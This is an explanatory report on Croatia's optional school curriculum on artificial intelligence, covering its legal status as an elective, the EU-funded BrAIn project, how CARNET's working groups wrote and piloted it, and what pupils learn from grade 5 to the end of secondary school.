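# Croatia's school curriculum on artificial intelligence

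## What did Croatia announce in February 2026, and what began that autumn?

"Artificial Intelligence: From Concept to Application" (*Umjetna inteligencija: od koncepta do primjene*) is a set of Croatian curriculum documents for teaching AI from grade 5 of primary school (age ten or eleven) to the last year of secondary school. The Croatian Academic and Research Network (CARNET), a public body, wrote it as part of BrAIn, an EU-funded project on AI in schools that runs from 2023 to 2029. Primary schools can offer the lessons as an extracurricular activity and secondary schools as an elective subject, for about an hour a week. The lessons are optional for both schools and pupils.

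On 16 February 2026 the news agency Hina reported, in *AI to be introduced as elective subject*, that the Ministry of Science, Education and Youth would extend the curriculum to every year of secondary school from the 2026/27 school year, by adding the first and fourth years. The curriculum already covered grades 5 to 8 of primary school and the second and third years of secondary school. The ministry counted 5,455 pupils in the programme, at 147 primary and 93 secondary schools. It also said that a review following a pilot in 2024/25 was changing the objectives, content, teaching methods and learning outcomes (what pupils should be able to do after the lessons).

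Hina reported that the curriculum would reach "all secondary school year groups". This does not necessarily mean all secondary schools, because a curriculum can cover every year group even if only a minority of schools teach it. How much the difference matters depends on who makes which decisions in Croatian schools and on the legal effect of the word "elective".

### Schools, the ministry and CARNET

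Croatian children spend eight years in primary school, usually between the ages of six and fifteen, and only primary school is compulsory. The education act, *Zakon o odgoju i obrazovanju u osnovnoj i srednjoj školi* (consolidated text, 2024), divides secondary schools into grammar schools (*gimnazije*), vocational schools and art schools. Grammar school takes four years and ends with the state matura, a national examination. Some vocational programmes last one to three years and others four or more, and pupils finish by producing and defending a final piece of work. "Every year of secondary school" therefore means a different number of years for different pupils, and those on a three-year vocational course don't reach the fourth-year lessons.

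The minister decides most of what these schools teach and adopts a curriculum for each ordinary subject. Under Article 27 of the act, the curriculum sets out the subject's purpose, its learning outcomes, the levels at which a pupil can master them, and how to teach and assess it. It can also list the qualifications a teacher needs. A separate document, the teaching plan (*nastavni plan*), sets out whether the subject is compulsory, how many hours it gets and in which grades. A Croatian curriculum is therefore something like a syllabus with guidance on teaching and marking, and adopting one does not by itself put a subject on the timetable.

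CARNET's documents are laid out much like a ministerial curriculum, with goals, outcomes, and chapters on teaching and assessment. But the act gives the power to adopt curricula to the minister and, for some kinds of lesson, to the school. CARNET can write and offer a curriculum for the AI lessons, but only the school can adopt it.

### What "elective" and "extracurricular" mean in law

The AI curriculum is a *fakultativni predmet*, one of two kinds of subject in the act that an English speaker might call elective. The other kind, the *izborni predmet*, is part of what the act calls the pupil's educational standard, along with the compulsory subjects. Pupils choose one when they enrol, or by 30 June for the following school year, and a secondary pupil who drops one has to replace it with another. A *fakultativni predmet* lies outside that standard. It serves pupils' interests as far as the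 school's means allow, and a pupil can complete secondary school without taking one.

The secondary school itself adopts the curriculum for an elective of this second kind. Every school has a yearly document, the school curriculum (*školski kurikulum*), which lists its electives, activities and projects. The teachers' council proposes it and the school board adopts it by 7 October of that school year. The school then sends it to the ministry by 15 October and publishes it on its website. A secondary school offers lessons based on CARNET's text by including them in this document, but its board is not required to include them.

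Pupils are free to choose whether to take an elective, but a parent must first consent in writing. Once they have opted for one, Article 27 obliges them to attend it for the whole teaching year.

Under CARNET's *Umjetna inteligencija* (2026), the document for the third and fourth years, the lessons also normally end in a grade, and the teacher chooses the methods of assessment. The provision that defines the elective subject covers attendance but has no rule on whether the grade counts toward the pupil's overall result, which may matter more than the syllabus to a sixteen-year-old deciding whether to add an hour to the school week.

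Primary schools use a looser form, the extracurricular activity. Under Article 35, schools organise these activities to meet pupils' needs and interests, and plan them in the same school curriculum. They are not a compulsory part of a pupil's workload, although the school may recognise them as fulfilling school duties. Article 35 does not require pupils to stay in an activity for the whole year, as secondary pupils must with an elective.

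In mathematics, by comparison, the minister sets the curriculum and the hours, and every pupil on the programme attends. A pupil whose health prevents them from taking part in a subject can be exempted, but only if a doctor proposes it and the teachers' council approves.

The consolidated text of the act includes amendments only up to 2022. The ministry's *Odluka o početku i završetku nastavne godine* (2026), the decision that set the calendar for the 2026/27 school year, cites two further amendments from 2023, so some details of these rules may have changed. The basic arrangement appears to be the same, since in 2026 CARNET still described the lessons as an extracurricular activity in primary schools and an elective in secondary schools.

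### From the announcement to the first of September

The documents came out in stages, starting with the middle grades. In answers to schools' questions from February 2025, CARNET (2025) said the lessons would normally be taught in grades 7 and 8 of primary school and the second and third years of secondary school. In September 2025, CARNET's *Umjetna inteligencija* (2025), a document for younger pupils, extended the series to grades 5 and 6. The series covered these grades when the ministry spoke to Hina.

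Two months after the announcement, on 24 April 2026, CARNET published a second, expanded edition. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, had earlier reported that CARNET would use 2025/26 to work in suggestions from the pilot. According to CARNET's *Extended editions of the curriculum "Artificial Intelligence"* (2026), the new edition also moved the secondary lessons to different years. To cover the first and fourth years as well, CARNET adapted the existing second- and third-year course for the first and second years, and began work on a new course for the third and fourth.

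That last part came out on 1 September 2026. Poslovni dnevnik's *Više umjetne inteligencije u školama*, written with Hina, said it completed the series from grade 5 to the end of secondary school. It reported that 121 primary and 84 secondary schools had taught the curriculum in 2025/26, somewhat fewer than the ministry had counted in February.

A school that wanted to teach the new part straight away had only about five weeks, from 1 September to the legal deadline of 7 October, to read the document, find a teacher, gauge interest, collect parents' consent and get the school board to approve the subject. CARNET had said in April that the document was coming, so a school could have started planning earlier, but without the text.

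Moving the course from the second and third years to the first and second also left some pupils between two versions. The new third-year document builds on outcomes from the first and second years, but a pupil who took the first half of the old course as a second-year in 2025/26 entered the third year in September 2026 without having taken the second half. CARNET recommends teaching each course in the year for which it was designed, but it lets schools run the activities in other years if their organisation requires it, and it leaves the choice and order of outcomes to the teacher. A school could therefore continue with the second half, and third-year AI lessons may differ between schools.

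### A document for every year

In its April notice, CARNET described the curricula as "neither an obligation nor a limitation". In context, this mostly means that teachers need not work through the curriculum from start to finish and can pick the outcomes that suit their pupils and their own competence. CARNET says the aim is "not uniform implementation". Teachers could have the same freedom in a compulsory subject, so the phrase alone does not establish what the ministry's expansion involved.

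The act's rules on electives and what CARNET has told schools directly are better evidence that schools are free to stay out. In later answers, from September 2025, CARNET (2025) set no minimum number of pupils for a group. It let the school and its teachers decide whether to hold the lessons based on pupils' interest, and accepted that some schools might not have enough interest. In the April notice that contains the phrase about obligation, CARNET also said its goal for the coming school year was to make curricula for every grade from the fifth onwards *available* to teachers and pupils. The ministry's plan describes the same event, but "available" is the more exact word for it.

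In the autumn of 2026, then, a curriculum document that schools could adopt became available for every year of secondary school. Neither provision of AI lessons nor attendance became general, so the phrase "rolled out to all secondary schools" would mislead most readers. For a fourth-year pupil to attend an AI lesson, a teacher has to be willing to give it, the school board has to include it, the pupil has to choose it and a parent has to sign. What the pupil learns depends on which outcomes the teacher selects.

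The scheme's only real obligation applies to schools that volunteer to join the BrAIn project. They must teach the curriculum at least twice before the project ends, which CARNET explains as one complete two-year course. After that they may stop. This gives their pupils some assurance that a course they begin will have a second year.

CARNET's staff talk about the curriculum as an offer to schools. On the day the series was complete, Bug.hr quoted Juraj Bilić, who heads the BrAIn project, in *Kurikuli o umjetnoj inteligenciji dostupni od 5. razreda osnovne*. Bilić argued that children already use AI and that their education about it should not be left to chance. He also said it was important that as many schools and teachers as possible recognise the opportunity. The two remarks are slightly in tension. If pupils get these lessons only where a school has the staff and the inclination, their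 education about AI still depends a good deal on chance, at least as far as this curriculum is concerned.

CroAI, Croatia's artificial intelligence association, had made a similar point in February. Its executive director, Lorena Barić, welcomed the plan but told Hina that uneven implementation, with support and equipment varying between schools, could open an "AI gap" between pupils. She worried more about preparing teachers than about the content. Her warning came without data, but it is plausible because the lessons are electives. The act ties electives to what a school can manage, and a school short of staff or computers can manage less.

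Still, an elective has advantages. It needs no ministerial teaching plan and takes no hours from other subjects. CARNET can also revise the text quickly, as it did between the pilot and April 2026, without changing what every pupil in the country must learn. This is useful because AI changes fast, and Barić too asked for a curriculum that stays flexible. The drawback is that not every pupil will be taught the subject, and those at schools with the fewest resources are probably the most likely to miss out.

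To make the lessons compulsory, the minister would have to adopt a curriculum and a teaching plan that require them. No such decision was known by early December 2026. Schools can join the BrAIn project until it closes at the end of August 2029, and the act would let them keep teaching the curriculum afterwards.

The project ends before any pupil can complete the continuous eight-year path from grade 5 to the end of secondary school. The first pupils who could have started it were in grade 5 in the autumn of 2025, when the document for their age group appeared. They finish primary school in the summer of 2029, just as the project ends, and a four-year secondary school in 2033.

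## How was the curriculum made, tested and revised?

CARNET began work on the curriculum in the autumn of 2023, a year before the pilot. Some Croatian pupils had already learned about AI at school. In the spring of 2021 the educational technology company STEMI and the communications software company Infobip ran a programme called School of the Future (*Škola budućnosti*) for about 1,000 pupils at 60 schools. CARNET's earlier programme, e-Schools (*e-Škole*), had put networks, computers and other equipment into schools.

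Croatia still had no plan for what pupils should learn about AI from one year to the next, according to a note from its government to other EU governments. The note, the Council of the European Union's *Navigating the AI Era* (2026), lists this first among five gaps that BrAIn was meant to fill. School of the Future did have a link to the eventual curriculum, as Marin Trošelj of STEMI was later one of the advisers to the group that wrote it.

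### The BrAIn project

BrAIn runs from 1 September 2023 to 1 September 2029 on a budget of EUR 15,993,222. Some summaries credit the whole sum to the European Social Fund Plus, the EU's fund for employment, education and social inclusion. According to the project's own page, CARNET's *Application of Artificial Intelligence-Based Digital Technologies in Education*, EU money covers 85% (about EUR 13.6 million) and the Croatian state budget pays the other 15% (about EUR 2.4 million). The page gives no separate figure for the curriculum, which is one activity within one of four strands:

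- Education and research covers the curriculum, digital teaching materials to go with it, training for school staff, and a long-term study of technology and pupils' wellbeing.
- Smart recommendations is a system that analyses pupils' results and habits, suggests what each pupil should work on, and sends early warnings to parents and teachers.
- The network strand gives CARNET software that finds and fixes faults on the school network before users notice them.
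- The cybersecurity strand automates the response to reported incidents and scans Croatian websites for weaknesses.

The second strand now includes a virtual learning assistant, a chatbot that answers pupils in Croatian by text or voice. In May 2026, Croatia told the Council of the European Union that the assistant was in its final testing phase.

The education ministry oversees CARNET, which has three partners in the project. They are the Agency for Vocational Education and Training and Adult Education, a public body; the Croatian Catholic University, which leads the wellbeing research; and CroAI, the AI association whose director warned of an "AI gap".

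The curriculum may have taken the form of extra lessons partly because of the project's formal goal, which CARNET describes as contributing to the quality and duration of the time pupils spend in education. Unlike a new unit in an existing computer science course, an elective or after-hours activity adds an hour to the school week.

### The working group

CARNET advertised for authors on 6 October 2023, five weeks after the project started. Its *Javni poziv za prijavu kandidata za članove/ice radne skupine* (2023) sought four specialists to work under a group leader. One was to be a psychologist or a pedagogue (in Croatia, a member of a school's staff who advises on teaching and pupils' development). Two were to be teachers with technical or science degrees, one from a primary school and one from a secondary school. These three needed at least five years' work in schools. The fourth, an AI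 specialist, needed five years in a private IT company.

CARNET ranked the qualified applicants by how many articles, handbooks or digital materials they had published on digital technology and how many courses or workshops they had taught on it. This favoured teachers who already trained other teachers. An applicant with a good classroom record but no publications could meet the minimum conditions and score no points.

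The group had about 15 days from its first meeting to propose a structure, 90 to deliver a draft and 130 to obtain CARNET's written approval. The secondary document is dated April 2024, six months after the advertisement.

By then the group had grown to nine authors, including the leader, and five advisers, because the call allowed CARNET to appoint extra people. The leader, Arjana Blažić, has a degree in teaching English and German. According to the first edition, which CARNET published that April, the members included teachers of computing, mathematics, languages and vocational subjects, as well as pedagogues, computing specialists and people from business. The advisers came from CARNET, the vocational agency, the Catholic University and STEMI.

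The list of authors includes fewer people from secondary schools than this description suggests. The same group wrote for primary and secondary pupils. The secondary document lists four of its nine authors at primary schools, one at a grammar school and none at a vocational school, although vocational pupils were to be a large part of the audience.

The group worked mainly from policy documents and existing courses. The first edition's bibliography includes UNESCO's 2022 survey of government-endorsed AI curricula, the European Commission's ethical guidelines for teachers, a Croatian beginners' handbook on AI and the University of Helsinki's free online course *Elements of AI*. It lists no trials of AI teaching. The group described the document as in line with scientific research, but they were referring to BrAIn's own research on technology and wellbeing, which was then in its first year.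 One of the advisers reported results from that research to the authors as they came in. These results could help the authors write about screen time or online abuse, but they had little bearing on how sixteen-year-olds come to understand machine learning.

CARNET recruited again in 2025, for a group that would write a new document for grades 5 and 6 and then revise the existing ones. A first call in February filled four places, including the leader's. A second call, CARNET's *Javni poziv za prijavu kandidata za dodatne članove/ice radne skupine* (2025), was for two more primary and two more secondary teachers. In this call, CARNET scored applicants on the same two criteria, each worth up to 15 points, and broke ties in favour of people who had worked on the first edition.

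Six of the nine authors whom CARNET named in September 2025, including Blažić, had also written the first edition. The newcomers were a co-founder of an AI company and two grammar school staff, so the group still had no author listed at a vocational school. CroAI had by then joined the advisers. The returning authors knew the reasons behind the original text, which can make revision quicker, but they were also revising their own work.

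The last recruitment was for the third and fourth years of secondary school. CARNET's *Public call for candidates to join the working group* (2026), published on 26 January, gave applicants until 3 February to apply. The brief had hardly changed since 2023. The group was to write a programme that would develop critical thinking about AI and other emerging technologies and prepare pupils for practical and creative work with them. The ministry's plan to cover every year of secondary school became public on 16 February, less than two weeks after applications closed for the group that had to write the missing part.

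In every round, the working group supplied the expertise, while CARNET managed the group's work and decided whether to accept the result. Under the 2025 call, CARNET paid the members only after approving the text and could rework it later without their consent.

### The pilot year

CARNET's documents show that pupils first took these lessons in 2024/25, although some accounts say 2023/24. The first edition, dated April 2024, near the end of the 2023/24 school year, refers to trial teaching in the future tense. A year later, CARNET's call for additional authors described the trial as under way in 2024/25. *AI subject curricula*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, also gave 2024/25 as the planned start of teaching. The earlier date probably refers to when the curriculum was written, which Cedefop places in 2023/24.

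Schools joined through a public call. In its May 2024 answers to their questions, CARNET (2024) said that the school, not the teacher who had applied, was committed to teaching the full two-year course. It also let schools put pupils of different ages in one group, so the pilot had no standard class.

The pilot's overall size is uncertain. Croatia's note to the Council of the European Union gives figures of 240 schools, nearly 5,200 pupils and more than 400 teachers for the pilot phase. But the ministry's count of schools in the programme in February 2026, a year later, was also 240. *Application of Artificial Intelligence-Based Digital Technologies in Education*, on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, gives the same number of schools, with 370 educators, as current figures. The number of schools may not have changed between the two years, but it seems at least as likely that the note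 used a later count for the pilot or counted everything since 2024 as one phase.

The vocational figures are firmer because Cedefop ties them to the 2024/25 school year, when 68 teachers and 1,018 pupils at 53 vocational schools took part. In *BrAIn*, a slightly later set of slides, Sandra Dobrić of ReferNet Croatia, which reports to Cedefop on vocational training, lists 110 teachers and 1,555 pupils at 60 vocational schools. She refers to "piloting" but puts these figures under the heading for 2025/26, so they most likely describe the year after the pilot.

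CARNET and its partners surveyed teachers after the pilot. Three quarters reported high or exceptional interest among pupils, according to Cedefop, and more than 90% said they would continue in 2025/26. According to Dobrić's slides, teachers thought pupils were more motivated when activities related to real life. They also mentioned success with projects with the local community, materials made for pupils with special needs, and demonstrations of algorithms through things pupils already cared about, such as computer-controlled characters in video games.

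The teachers also complained that they were short of time, and they wanted more training, teaching materials and examples of good practice to help them plan. CARNET had provided training during the pilot, which some of them evidently found insufficient.

The best-documented evidence from pupils is an April 2025 survey of 135 pupils at 16 vocational schools. Cedefop reports that they most liked hands-on work with AI, the relaxed atmosphere, their teachers' engagement, discussions of ethics, multimedia content and working together. Most thought the subject would be useful for their future occupation, general digital literacy and creativity. But some found it hard to see what AI had to do with their own field, and some worried that AI would replace human jobs.

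Alongside the surveys, CARNET ran action research, in which teachers study their own lessons. They try something, record what happens, adjust it and compare results with colleagues. CARNET's *Presentation of research results on the experimental application of the curriculum* (2025) reports that 27 teachers at 25 schools took part, in five mentored groups. Croatia's note to the Council gives the number of teachers as 28. CARNET also held focus groups on activities, working methods and difficulties, and collected recommendations for the revision. It presented the results to teachers in a webinar on 21 November 2025.

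### What the pilot can show

This was a sensible design for improving a document. A teacher who has tried to cover an outcome in class knows whether it takes one lesson or four, whether the suggested activity suits the age group, and whether the tools work in Croatian. Twenty-seven teachers comparing notes over a year can find most of the serious problems of this kind. A large controlled experiment would have been slower and less informative about such details.

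The published figures do not show whether pupils learned anything from the course. None of them compares what pupils understood before it with what they understood after it, and no comparison group is known. Pupils' knowledge of AI could have improved during 2024/25 without any lessons, since many of them were using chatbots anyway. Grades do not settle the question either, because the first edition left each teacher to choose the methods of assessment, so a top grade at one school need not mean the same as a top grade at another. Teachers could also choose among the learning outcomes, so two classes in the pilot may have covered rather different material.

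The favourable opinions are hard to generalise because schools had to apply, teachers had to want to teach the subject, and pupils had to opt for an extra hour. People tend to like what they have chosen, so these opinions are a poor guide to how a compulsory class would react. The pupil survey was also small, with 135 respondents, equal to about 13% of the vocational pupils in the pilot. Cedefop does not explain how the 16 schools or the pupils in them came to take part.

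More than 90% of teachers said they intended to continue, but this figure needs careful interpretation because their schools had already promised to teach both years of the course. A school that began in September 2024 would normally teach the second year in 2025/26, so many teachers were being asked whether they would finish a course their school was committed to finishing. Their answers are still somewhat informative, because individual teachers had made no such promise and could have stepped back.

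The few criticisms, by contrast, probably deserve extra weight because they came from pupils who had chosen the subject and had reason to expect it to be useful. If some of these pupils still could not connect it with their occupation, less interested pupils would presumably find that harder.

CARNET commissioned and approved the curriculum, then evaluated the trial with its project partners. This is normal when the purpose is to improve a text, and the published summaries do report complaints. But a judgement on whether the curriculum works would be more convincing from someone with no stake in it.

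CARNET could have evaluated the curriculum more rigorously at little cost. Because schools were joining in stages, it could have given the same short test to pupils in the pilot and to pupils at schools that planned to start a year later. The two groups would still have differed in some other ways, but comparing their results would have given some idea of what the lessons added.

### From the first edition to the second

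The revision took longer than CARNET first planned. Under CARNET's call of October 2023, the original working group was to finish everything, including the revision, by 31 May 2025. The pilot ended in June 2025, so that schedule left no time to use a full year's results. The 2025 call moved the deadline to 31 May 2026, and the second edition came out about five weeks before that deadline.

CARNET's project plan scheduled regular teaching to begin in 2025/26, the same school year the authors were revising the text. For most of that year, then, teachers of grades 7 and 8 and of the secondary course used the first edition. The pilot had already shown what needed changing, but the changes were not yet available to them.

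In its April 2026 notice, CARNET said it had adapted the goals, outcomes, key content and teaching recommendations in response to feedback from teachers in the pilot. The notice does not list the changes to each outcome. Their general direction can be seen in the two documents CARNET has written since the pilot, one for grades 5 and 6 and one for the third and fourth years of secondary school. The second edition probably follows the same direction, because the group that wrote the document for grades 5 and 6 also had to revise the older texts, and the last part is based on the second edition.

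The clearest change was in the treatment of safety. In the 2023 call, cybersecurity was to receive special attention. Two of the seven suggested outcomes were about cybersecurity rules, and a third was about resisting manipulation and abuse online. The 2024 CARNET document had 16 outcomes, eight for each year, in two domains. The second domain, "Safe and responsible use", included an outcome each year on applying internet safety rules in connection with AI. Its topics also included online safety and the prevention of cyberbullying.

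In both later documents, the domain is called simply "Responsible use". Its list of topics no longer includes internet safety and cyberbullying, although the lessons still cover the protection of personal data. Human oversight of AI, which the first edition's goals and topic lists do not mention, has been added. It means that a person checks what a system produces and stays responsible for it. The 2026 document for older pupils also lists dependence on technology and AI's effects on democracy and social justice.

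This was not simply CARNET's instruction to the authors, since the 2025 call still suggested an outcome on basic cybersecurity rules for grades 5 and 6. The resulting document has three outcomes on responsible use for grade 5, covering online behaviour, responsible use of AI, and judging AI-generated content. It is unclear how much the pilot contributed to this. Human oversight was becoming a theme of official policy in the same period, and Croatia's guidelines on AI in the classroom, published in the same month as the second edition, also stress it.

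Teachers in the pilot asked for help choosing tools, so CARNET produced a separate overview of AI tools for learning and teaching, with notes on using them in school. CARNET states that including a tool in the overview is not an endorsement. Keeping the list separate from the curriculum is practical because products change much faster than learning outcomes. The first edition of the curriculum, for example, named Snapchat's My AI chatbot in its description of what pupils should learn.

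Other requests could not be met by editing the text. Teachers had asked for more training and more examples of good practice, and Cedefop reported plans for additional training, updated materials and a community of practice in 2025/26. Teachers also reported a shortage of time, but it is unclear from Dobrić's slides whether they meant lesson time or preparation time. The revision added no lesson time. The third-year course has 35 hours, the same as each year of the first edition, and the fourth-year course has 32. The April notice stresses that teachers may leave outcomes out, but they could already do so under the first edition.

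The revised curriculum responds less clearly to the vocational pupils who doubted that AI had much to do with their field. CARNET still offers the same text to grammar and vocational schools. The document for the third and fourth years covers new occupations and changes in the labour market, though the first edition already had a learning outcome on careers. It also has pupils design a digital solution to a problem from their own surroundings, and a vocational teacher could choose one from the workshop or the kitchen. Apprentice cooks and future electricians still depend on their teachers for examples from their own trades.

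### Why the secondary course moved down a year

The ministry's plan to add the first and fourth years, taken literally, would have required writing both an introduction and a sequel to the existing course. CARNET instead moved the existing course down a year, so only the sequel had to be written.

CARNET said it wanted a continuous path in which outcomes build on one another from grade to grade. It did not explain why that required the move, but the first edition suggests a reason. Its first outcome for secondary pupils was to recognise the basic concepts of AI, so another introductory course the year before would have covered much of the same material. With the beginners' course in the first two years, the sequel could go on to harder tasks, such as evaluating data and designing solutions.

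The move also explains why two sources from the same period disagree. Croatia's note of May 2026 to the Council lists the secondary course for years 2 and 3, as schools had been teaching it until then. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform lists it for years 1 and 2, which matches the new edition.

### Grades 5 and 6, and the last two years

The pilot covered four of the eight school years for which Croatia now has a curriculum document. Applications to join the group writing for grades 5 and 6 closed on 30 April 2025, and the text appeared that September. Much of the work must have been done in the summer holidays, when there were no classes to test it on. The text for the third and fourth years came out seven months after applications for its working group closed.

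| Document | Published | Classroom trial |
|---|---|---|
| First edition: grades 7–8 and secondary years 2–3 | 2024 | Pilot, 2024/25 |
| Grades 5–6 | September 2025 | None known before publication |
| Second edition: grades 7–8 and secondary years 1–2 | April 2026 | Revised after the pilot of the first edition |
| Secondary years 3–4 | September 2026 | None known before publication |

Those who wrote the untested parts had some guidance. For grades 5 and 6, the advisers passed on findings from the action research, and the call specified simple language, group work and few technical details. But the teachers in the pilot had used texts written for thirteen-year-olds and older. A report that an activity worked in grade 7 is only indirect evidence about ten-year-olds, who may read more slowly and are too young for many AI tools.

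The gap may be more serious for the third and fourth years, because the material is more demanding. Under the CARNET document for those years, pupils are expected to judge the quality of data, record how they used it, and design and test their own digital solution, in about an hour a week. Teachers in the pilot complained of too little time even with an easier course. The first classes to use the new text, in 2026/27, are in effect testing it.

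## What do pupils learn, from grade 5 to the end of secondary school?

CARNET laid out the parts of the curriculum in much the same way. Each year has two domains, or groups of topics, one on applying AI and the other on using it responsibly. Each domain has learning outcomes, key content and suggested activities. Most headings pair AI with "emerging technologies", such as robotics and augmented reality, but little of the text covers these technologies.

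Pupils have one 45-minute lesson a week. This comes to 35 lessons a year, except in the fourth year of secondary school, which has 32 because final-year pupils finish classes three weeks early. A pupil who took the lessons every year from grade 5 would have 277 of them, or about 208 hours.

### Grades 5 and 6

CARNET sets seven outcomes for each of these grades, four on applying AI and three on using it responsibly. In grade 5, pupils work towards many of them with the teacher's help. They learn basic terms such as algorithm, data and learning from examples, and find AI in familiar things such as robot vacuum cleaners, automatic subtitles and suggested videos. They use translation and read-aloud tools for schoolwork and make a simple story, picture or quiz. They do much of this with ready-made prompts, which are the instructions a user gives an AI tool.

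The outcomes on responsible use cover rules of behaviour online, the traces people leave there, and when to protect personal data. Pupils also check AI-generated content against another source, such as a textbook, before they share it.

In grade 6, pupils return to most of these topics with less help. They explain the terms in their own words, adapt ready-made prompts by changing the keywords, and distinguish their own contribution to a piece of work from the tool's. They learn to spot stereotypes in generated content and to deal with phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or other data. The main new subject is data. Pupils should be able to describe how its amount and quality affect an AI tool, and explain how the tool "learns" from it.

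In a typical grade 6 task, pupils prepare pictures of fruit and vegetables to train an image-recognition tool, then test it on new pictures. The training process adjusts the tool until its answers match the labels on the pictures, without anyone giving it a rule for what an apple looks like. CARNET suggests preparing both a good and a bad set of pictures. If every apple in the bad set is red and every pear is green, the tool may rely on colour instead of shape, and will then probably label a green apple as a pear. Eleven-year-olds can see this happen, and the same fault causes much more serious errors in systems that adults use.

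In the lists for these grades, CARNET defines an alternative narrative as a version of a story that questions the generally accepted one and encourages critical thinking. This could confuse pupils, who learn about fake news in the same lessons, because conspiracy theories also question accepted accounts. A teacher would need to add that an alternative narrative needs evidence too.

### Grades 7 and 8, and the first two years of secondary school

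The second edition covers these four years, which also have 35 hours each, according to Bug.hr. At the end of grade 6, pupils are still adapting prepared prompts and judging results by criteria that the teacher supplies. By the third year of secondary school, CARNET expects them to assess the quality of data and choose a suitable way of applying AI to a problem. This suggests that in between they have to learn to write their own prompts, explain how a model gets its answers from data, and check those answers without a ready-made list of criteria. This fits Bug.hr's summary, which says that secondary pupils learn in more detail how AI models work and how the underlying data can affect the results, along with ethical questions and possible bias.

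A grade 7 or 8 class could, for example, ask a chatbot ten questions about its own town and check the answers at the local library. Pupils could then sort the mistakes into outdated facts, made-up facts and misread questions.

The video-game characters that some teachers used in the pilot would be a good basis for a task in the early secondary years. A character may follow fixed rules, such as chasing a nearby player and otherwise walking up and down. Pupils can write rules like these on paper, then discuss what would change if the program learned its moves from thousands of recorded games.

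The lessons at the two school levels probably overlap. The first edition's secondary course began with basic concepts, as grade 5 does now. Because the lessons are optional, a secondary teacher has to expect complete beginners, so overlap is hard to avoid. Pupils who have followed the lessons since grade 5 may spend part of their first secondary year on material they already know, unless the teacher skips it.

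### The third and fourth years of secondary school

The document for the last two years has 15 outcomes, eight in the third year and seven in the fourth. CARNET says pupils move gradually from understanding and applying AI to analysing, evaluating and designing. Most third-year outcomes have a counterpart in the fourth year.

| Domain | Third year (35 hours): the pupil... | Fourth year (32 hours): the pupil... |
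|---|---|---|
| Applying AI | critically evaluates how society uses AI | critically evaluates trends in AI and their effects |
| Applying AI | assesses the quality of data and its effect on a digital solution | (no separate outcome) |
| Applying AI | designs a digital solution to a problem from their own surroundings | plans how to present a digital solution and put it to use in the community |
| Applying AI | assesses their own use of AI in learning and problem-solving | builds AI tools into their own ways of learning and solving problems |
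| Applying AI | analyses how trends in AI affect education and careers | assesses how new technologies affect personal, social and working life |
| Responsible use | assesses effects on digital wellbeing | assesses effects on social responsibility and democratic values |
| Responsible use | assesses risks and potential in everyday and working life | writes guidelines for responsible and ethical use |
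| Responsible use | analyses responsible use in the digital environment | evaluates responsible use in the digital environment |

The domain on applying AI is mainly practical. In a typical third-year task, pupils pick a problem at their school or in the neighbourhood, build a first version of a solution, test it, improve it and document each stage. CARNET suggests projects such as organising school activities or supporting pupils with learning difficulties. In the fourth year, pupils plan how people could use a solution, what resources it would need and how to tell whether it succeeds.

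The responsible-use domain covers how AI affects pupils and society. Topics include privacy, copyright, disinformation and how people form opinions. The fourth-year tasks include writing rules for using AI at school and a protocol for ethical or security incidents, both of which a school could adopt.

A teacher would struggle to cover all eight third-year outcomes in the 35 school hours available. CARNET breaks them into 34 smaller steps. Some need only a short discussion, but designing and testing a digital solution could easily take ten lessons. Teachers therefore have to choose among the outcomes, both to fit the time and to suit their pupils.

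None of the 15 outcomes requires pupils to train a model or write a program. The general goals mention programming, and the suggested activities include training models, but a class could meet the outcome on designing a solution by setting up an existing chatbot for some purpose at school. Teachers and pupils who don't program can therefore take part in the course, but some pupils can finish the last two years without seeing a model learn from data.

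### The technical terms

CARNET lists most of the technical terms for older pupils without defining them, so explaining them falls to the teacher.

Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on an enormous amount of text. The model repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word, and after each round the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation a little more likely. Further training makes it better at following instructions. The model does not store its training text as a collection of documents, and it can produce a fluent sentence that contains a wrong date. Pupils also learn about the difference between general-purpose and specialised models, and about multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text.

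Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model documents to work from. A program searches a chosen collection for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to write its answer. A school could set this up with its own rulebook, so that a parent who asks how to excuse an absence gets an answer based on the relevant rule. The answer will still be wrong if the search finds the wrong rule or last year's version. Pupils who understand both steps know to check the retrieved passage as well as the answer.

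An AI agent can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Its developers connect a model to tools such as a web browser, a calendar or a program that runs code. The model selects a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide the work or check one another. An agent's mistakes can do more harm than a chatbot's because the agent may act on them, for example by booking a train ticket for the wrong date.

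Explainable AI, or XAI, is a set of methods for finding out why a system produced a particular result. With an image classifier, one method is to cover a photograph one part at a time and record how much the answer changes. If hiding the table changes the answer more than hiding the apple on it, the classifier is relying on the wrong object. Asking a chatbot to explain its answer is a weaker test, because the explanation is also generated text and may not match how the model reached the answer.

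A model card is a short fact sheet about a model. According to CARNET, it covers the model's purpose, its input and output data, how it works, and its limitations and risks. Pupils analyse model cards and write their own in both years.

Training data can be real, such as photographs or survey answers, or synthetic, meaning generated by a program, such as computer-drawn apples in many kinds of light. Synthetic data can be cheap and free of personal details, and they can supply rare cases, but they may leave out things the program's makers didn't think of. In a fourth-year exercise, pupils train and test models on both kinds of data. To judge which model would work better in a kitchen, they should test both models on the same real photographs, because a model trained on drawings may do very well on drawings but badly on photographs of real fruit.

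### The risks

Bias is a systematic error that affects some people or cases more than others. It often comes from the data. If a company trains a recruitment program on its past decisions, the program will tend to repeat the company's past preferences. CARNET has third-year pupils assess what bias means for fairness and equality, and fourth-year pupils study discrimination in automated decisions.

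A hallucination is false or invented content that a model presents as fact, such as a reference to a book that does not exist. Pupils learn to check for this by lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what other sources say about it. In the fourth year they also learn SIFT, a four-step routine: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their origin.

CARNET treats over-reliance on AI as a matter of both wellbeing and learning. Third-year pupils compare work they did alone with work they did with AI, and judge how AI affects their reasoning and creativity. For example, pupils could write one summary unaided and another with a chatbot, then check a week later which they remember better. There is some tension between this exercise and the fourth-year outcome, in which pupils make AI part of how they learn, but pupils who have made the comparison honestly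 can better decide when not to use AI.

Pupils also learn about anthropomorphism, the habit of treating a system as if it were a person. Fourth-year pupils practise describing AI in technical terms, for example by writing that a model generated an answer rather than that it "thought" about the question.

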